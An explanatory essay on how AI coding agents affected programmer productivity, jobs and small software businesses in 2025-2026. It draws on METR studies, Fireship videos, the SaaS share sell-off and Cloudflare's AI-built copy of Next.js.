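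The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay from the AI teaching group fast.ai, uses this gap to question enthusiasts' reports of their own productivity. The gap is also decent evidence for the "overhyped" view, since even experts working on their own projects misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI is "useful to experienced developers." Someone who has worked on a project for five years already knows where everything is, so AI has less to offer. The same person might gain a lot in an unfamiliar project, where experience still helps in judging the AI's work. By October, more developers had also switched to agents like Claude Code.

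METR began another study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without.

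This hides the largest gains. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, METR measures a saving of zero. METR therefore thinks that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year before.

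The new results fit Fireship's October verdict better than the original trial did. An 18% saving in time means that ten programmers can do the work of about twelve, which is useful but far from the work of a hundred. Meta's 30% rise in output per engineer is in the same range, though Meta may have measured it quite differently. Some developers reported much larger speedups to METR, but the first trial had shown how unreliable such estimates can be.

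## 2026: coding agents, the job market and one-person software businesses

On January 14, 2026, Fireship published "The unhinged world of tech in 2026," a nine-minute video about the year's trends. Its description, which LunarCrush indexes, lists the developer job market first and the AI bubble second, before robots, nuclear power and quantum computing.

### Code janitors and the AI bubble

According to two machine-written summaries, Wordspike's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026* (2026) and Summify's *The unhinged world of tech in 2026*, Fireship's main points about jobs were that AI tools have not replaced human engineers and that their messy code creates work for "code janitors" who clean it up. Fireship also cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that software development jobs will grow 15% through 2034. In Wordspike's version, the job market has been difficult since companies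 pulled back in 2023, but the tools are nowhere close to replacing engineers.

This is the channel's most direct documented answer to the replacement claim, and it includes reasons. The optimism seems to have been specific to programmers, since Wordspike lists middle managers, graphic designers and the experts on Stack Overflow among AI's victims in the video.

The forecast is weaker support than it looks. Growth of 15% over about a decade is only 1.4% a year. The forecast also covers total employment, so it could come true even while beginners struggle to find a first job. The bureau made it before the agents of 2026 existed.

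The janitor argument gets weaker as agents improve, and so does the 2025 argument that programmers are needed to catch AI's errors. The job also suits people who already read code well, so it doesn't help beginners much.

Fireship thought AI companies' valuations were irrational and language models had plateaued, citing the disappointing GPT-5. But Fireship also thought hype could keep the money coming for a few more years, and that stock market listings by SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic might mark the bubble's peak.

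Models were still improving in 2026. This matters most for jobs, because a plateau would have let programmers rely on the models' current failings to last. METR reported on November 20, 2026, that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, and rates a model by the length at which it succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

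Fireship's prediction about stock market listings has been more accurate. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether that was the peak, but a peak wouldn't settle much about jobs, because AI companies could be badly overpriced and still sell tools that do a programmer's work.

### Software subscriptions in February

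On February 2, Anthropic announced a plug-in that helps Claude review contracts and draft nondisclosure agreements. Technology shares lost $285 billion in value within 24 hours, according to *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026). Shares of companies that sell software by subscription, known as software as a service (SaaS), fell especially hard. The sell-off lasted for weeks and became known as the "SaaSpocalypse."

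Fireship released "How AI is breaking the SaaS business model" on February 17. According to Summify's page of the same title, Fireship blamed AI for the fall in shares of companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, and argued that charging per user stops making sense once an agent can do the work of many people.

Suppose a company pays $50 a month for each of 100 support workers to use a program, or $5,000 in total. If agents let 40 workers handle the same requests, the bill falls to $2,000, although the program is as useful as before. The vendor could respond by charging for each request. So the argument, if correct, is a problem for per-user pricing more than for software itself. We can't infer from it how many programmers the vendor will need, or from the share prices, which reflect what investors expected customers to do. Kahn's headline includes the words "history and economics say something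 else."

The video was less reassuring for programmers than the one in January. Summify describes a world in which bosses build apps themselves with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and hand developers thousands of lines of generated code to debug, which again makes the developer a code janitor. The ending was more hopeful, suggesting that developers could direct many agents at once, with one fixing bugs while others update documentation or scan logs.

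The example was Oz, Warp's platform for running coding agents. Warp had sponsored Fireship in 2025 and apparently sponsored this video too, so the video's clearest career suggestion also described its sponsor's product. The advice may still be good, but Fireship had a reason to give it either way.

### Fireship's case that indie hackers could go first

Unlike employees of large software companies, indie hackers have no employer between them and the customer, and Fireship has argued in a video that they may be the first developers to go extinct. Pieter Levels, who made the flight simulator in the vibe coding video, summarized that argument in a post on X, *Indie hackers may be the first type of developer to go extinct*.

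His post is undated. He mentions Claude Code in it, so the video came out after February 2025, most likely in 2026, when the same worry was pushing down software shares. Summify lists no title that fits the video between January 14 and March 9, 2026, but its list may be incomplete.

The wording is also Levels's, not Fireship's. He puts only one phrase in quotation marks, saying the disruption can "fertilize the soil" for some people, and that phrase may come from the video. Levels has his own interest in the subject, since he sells a book about building startups without funding.

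In his summary, the argument starts with how indie hackers worked over the past decade. They learned to code, found a niche, released a small subscription product, posted about its revenue on X, and tried again if it failed. This worked because coding was hard and expensive, so the ability to build a product mattered far more than the idea. Now an AI subscription can build it for about $20 a month. A customer who pays $29 a month for a product can ask Claude Code for a better version and have it in 20 minutes.

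AI also makes indie hackers much more productive, but it fills their market with people who previously couldn't build anything. Posting about a product's progress used to be free advertising, but now it gives those people a plan to copy. In his summary, Levels expects all of this to accelerate as AI gets cheaper and smarter, and thinks the people who do well will be those who master distribution, branding or proprietary data.

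This claim differs from the one about hiring, because an indie hacker has no employer. But it undercuts Fireship's own advice from 2022, which listed building an app good enough to charge for as one way for a beginner to create a job.

### What a homemade copy costs

The $29-a-month product costs $348 a year and the AI subscription costs $240, so a customer who buys the AI only to replace the product saves $108. If the customer's time is worth $50 an hour, that covers a little over two hours of work. Building the copy takes 20 minutes, so the copy costs more than the original if fixing and updating it takes more than about nine minutes a month.

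Building the tool is a much better deal for someone who already pays for the AI, because they save the full $348, which covers about 33 minutes of upkeep a month. Other customers could subscribe to the AI for one month, build the tool and cancel, but they would then have no AI to repair it. So the threat to indie hackers depends a lot on how many of their customers already have a coding agent, and most customers for products aimed at programmers probably do.

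The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes a real case close to Fireship's example, with the same 20 minutes of work but a much cheaper product. The product cost $120 a year, half as much as a $20-a-month AI subscription, so replacing it makes sense mainly for people who already pay for the AI. The story also comes from a newsletter for engineers, and a florist might have needed longer.

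The same article is skeptical that AI will kill larger services. Its example is Workday, which makes software for personnel departments and keeps up with legal requirements for its customers. Someone who copied Workday's screens in a weekend would still lack a team to follow changes in employment law. Most indie products offer nothing like this, which is a reason to think Fireship worried about the right group.

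Customers may also dislike building their own software. Willison (2026) quotes one such customer, the political writer Matthew Yglesias, who wrote in a since-deleted post that he had decided after five months that he didn't want to vibe code. He wanted "professionally managed software companies" to use AI and sell him better and cheaper products.

Rob Walling, who hosts a podcast for founders of small software companies, thinks Fireship is wrong about which software companies will go out of business first. In *Is SaaS dead now that AI can build an app*, he calls self-hosting a "fantasy" and argues that the real danger is to overpriced incumbents, not to founders who build without investors. He has an interest in saying so, since the same page advertises a conference for such founders.

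Still, he has a point. Replacing a $29-a-month product saves a customer only $348 a year, which is too little to justify the effort, but replacing one that costs $50,000 leaves enough money to pay someone, such as an indie hacker with a coding agent, to do it well.

But the same indie hacker can be undercut in turn. A founder with 200 customers at $29 a month takes in $5,800 a month. If a copy appears at $9 and the founder has to match it, they would need about 645 customers to keep that income. This looks like a bigger danger than customers building their own versions, because it takes only one competitor spending 20 minutes on a copy.

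A well-known brand or a large following helps against a competitor who copies the product, since customers have to hear of the copy and trust it with their data. It helps less against a customer who builds a private tool, since that customer doesn't have to win anyone's trust. Of the advantages in Levels's summary, only proprietary data protects a founder from both.

### A copy of Next.js for $1,100

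A much larger copying job tests the point about maintenance. In February 2026 one engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used AI to rebuild Next.js, the most popular framework for React apps. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* puts the cost at about $1,100 in AI usage and reports that the result, vinext, built apps up to four times faster in early benchmarks. The $1,100 excludes the engineer's pay, which would be nearly $4,000 for the week at a salary of $200,000 a year.

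The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that a project like this would once have taken years of engineering work. It argues that upkeep should also take less effort, and that a single engineer might maintain vinext part-time. If that is right, the nine minutes a month in the earlier example may be enough to maintain a small tool.

Vercel, the company behind Next.js, attacked vinext as unfit for production. Faulkner replied, in effect, that customers already run it in production. Each company was arguing for its own product, and vinext was only a week old, too new for anyone to know how much maintenance it would need over five years.

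Fireship's March 2 video on the dispute, "Cloudflare just slop forked Next.js," took its title from Vercel's insult. According to Summify's *Cloudflare just slop forked Next.js…*, the presenter tried the tool on the channel's newsletter site and found that builds were about five times faster, but warned that converting an app could break parts of it. The lesson was that programmers still need to understand computer science, because code that AI writes quickly isn't necessarily correct. Summify also mentions a Brilliant course on designing algorithms, so the lesson probably led into an advertisement.

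### A narrower reassurance

Fireship had also defended the programmer's role on January 20, in "A brief history of programming." Summify's *A brief history of programming* and Wordspike's *A brief history of programming* (2026) both report that it emphasizes human thinking. In Summify's version, thinking remains the core of the job, and AI changes how people write code but doesn't replace the thinking.

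In early 2026 Fireship repeated its reassurance of 2025, but it addressed fewer people and promised them less. In October 2025 it had presented AI as a useful tool for experienced developers. By March 2026 it described the programmer's remaining work as cleaning up, directing agents and knowing enough to judge the result, none of which requires writing much code. For indie hackers, it replaced the reassurance with a warning and a few suggestions for those whose businesses survive.

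Some career advice attributed to these videos may come from the software that summarizes them rather than from Fireship. Wordspike's page on the January video, for example, advises programmers to branch out into maintaining AI systems, but also recommends lobbying for privacy protections and investing in nuclear companies.

Fireship was more interested in using agents by the spring. In the description of *I finally found a use case for OpenClaw…* (April 23, 2026), the narrator recalls the AI agent's "record number of security advisories" in January and says its creator, Peter Steinberger, "convinced me to give it another shot." The video was sponsored by Hostinger, a web host that sells hosting for OpenClaw. More than a thousand viewers liked a comment calling the whole thing an ad.

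### Programmers' jobs in 2026

In February 2026, the creator of Claude Code said that the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). That prediction is far bolder than any in Fireship's documented videos.

Anthropic, his own employer, still had engineers when Claude was writing most of its code. In an October securities filing that Infobae reported on, the company said that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Amodei's 2025 forecast of 90% had therefore come true at his own company, though Anthropic is hardly typical, since it makes the tool. Its engineers increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, and each was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

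The 45-fold increase is in the amount of code, which doesn't mean that one engineer now does the work of 45. METR's result also leaves work for people, because the model fails at 27-hour tasks half the time. A hundred such tasks would take 2,700 hours by hand. If checking each attempt takes three hours, using the agent would take 300 hours of checking and 1,350 hours of redoing the failures, a saving of 39%. An employer could use the saved time to build more or to employ fewer people.

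Some employers did cut staff early in the year. The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Amazon was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs and Pinterest was cutting 15% of its staff, although both were profitable. In its view, both companies had timed the cuts to precede their earnings announcements. Not all of these people were programmers, and a profitable company may cut jobs to please investors, so the layoffs are weak evidence that agents had taken over anyone's work.

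Beginners have more reason to worry. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the AI companies Replika and Wabi, has stopped hiring junior engineers, partly because of AI, according to Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*. Like Shopify's memo, her decision wouldn't show up in layoff figures. Platformer also cites Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who expects a long "messy middle" in which AI job losses fall mostly on some of the best-paid workers.

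One founder's experience doesn't represent the whole job market, though. The Pragmatic Engineer described a startup with the opposite problem: it had searched for a junior AI engineer for two months without hiring one. Both stories could be true if employers still want beginners, but only those who can already run agents well. Dash (2026) writes in *What do coders do after AI?* that language models can now act almost as "entire software factories," and someone has to know how to operate them.

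Learning to do that can take a long time. The Pragmatic Engineer also described a product manager who got an engineering job specifically for being "AI-native," after spending 2,500 hours building things with agents, which is more than 14 months at 40 hours a week. In 2022 Fireship had told beginners that three to six months on one impressive app might be enough.
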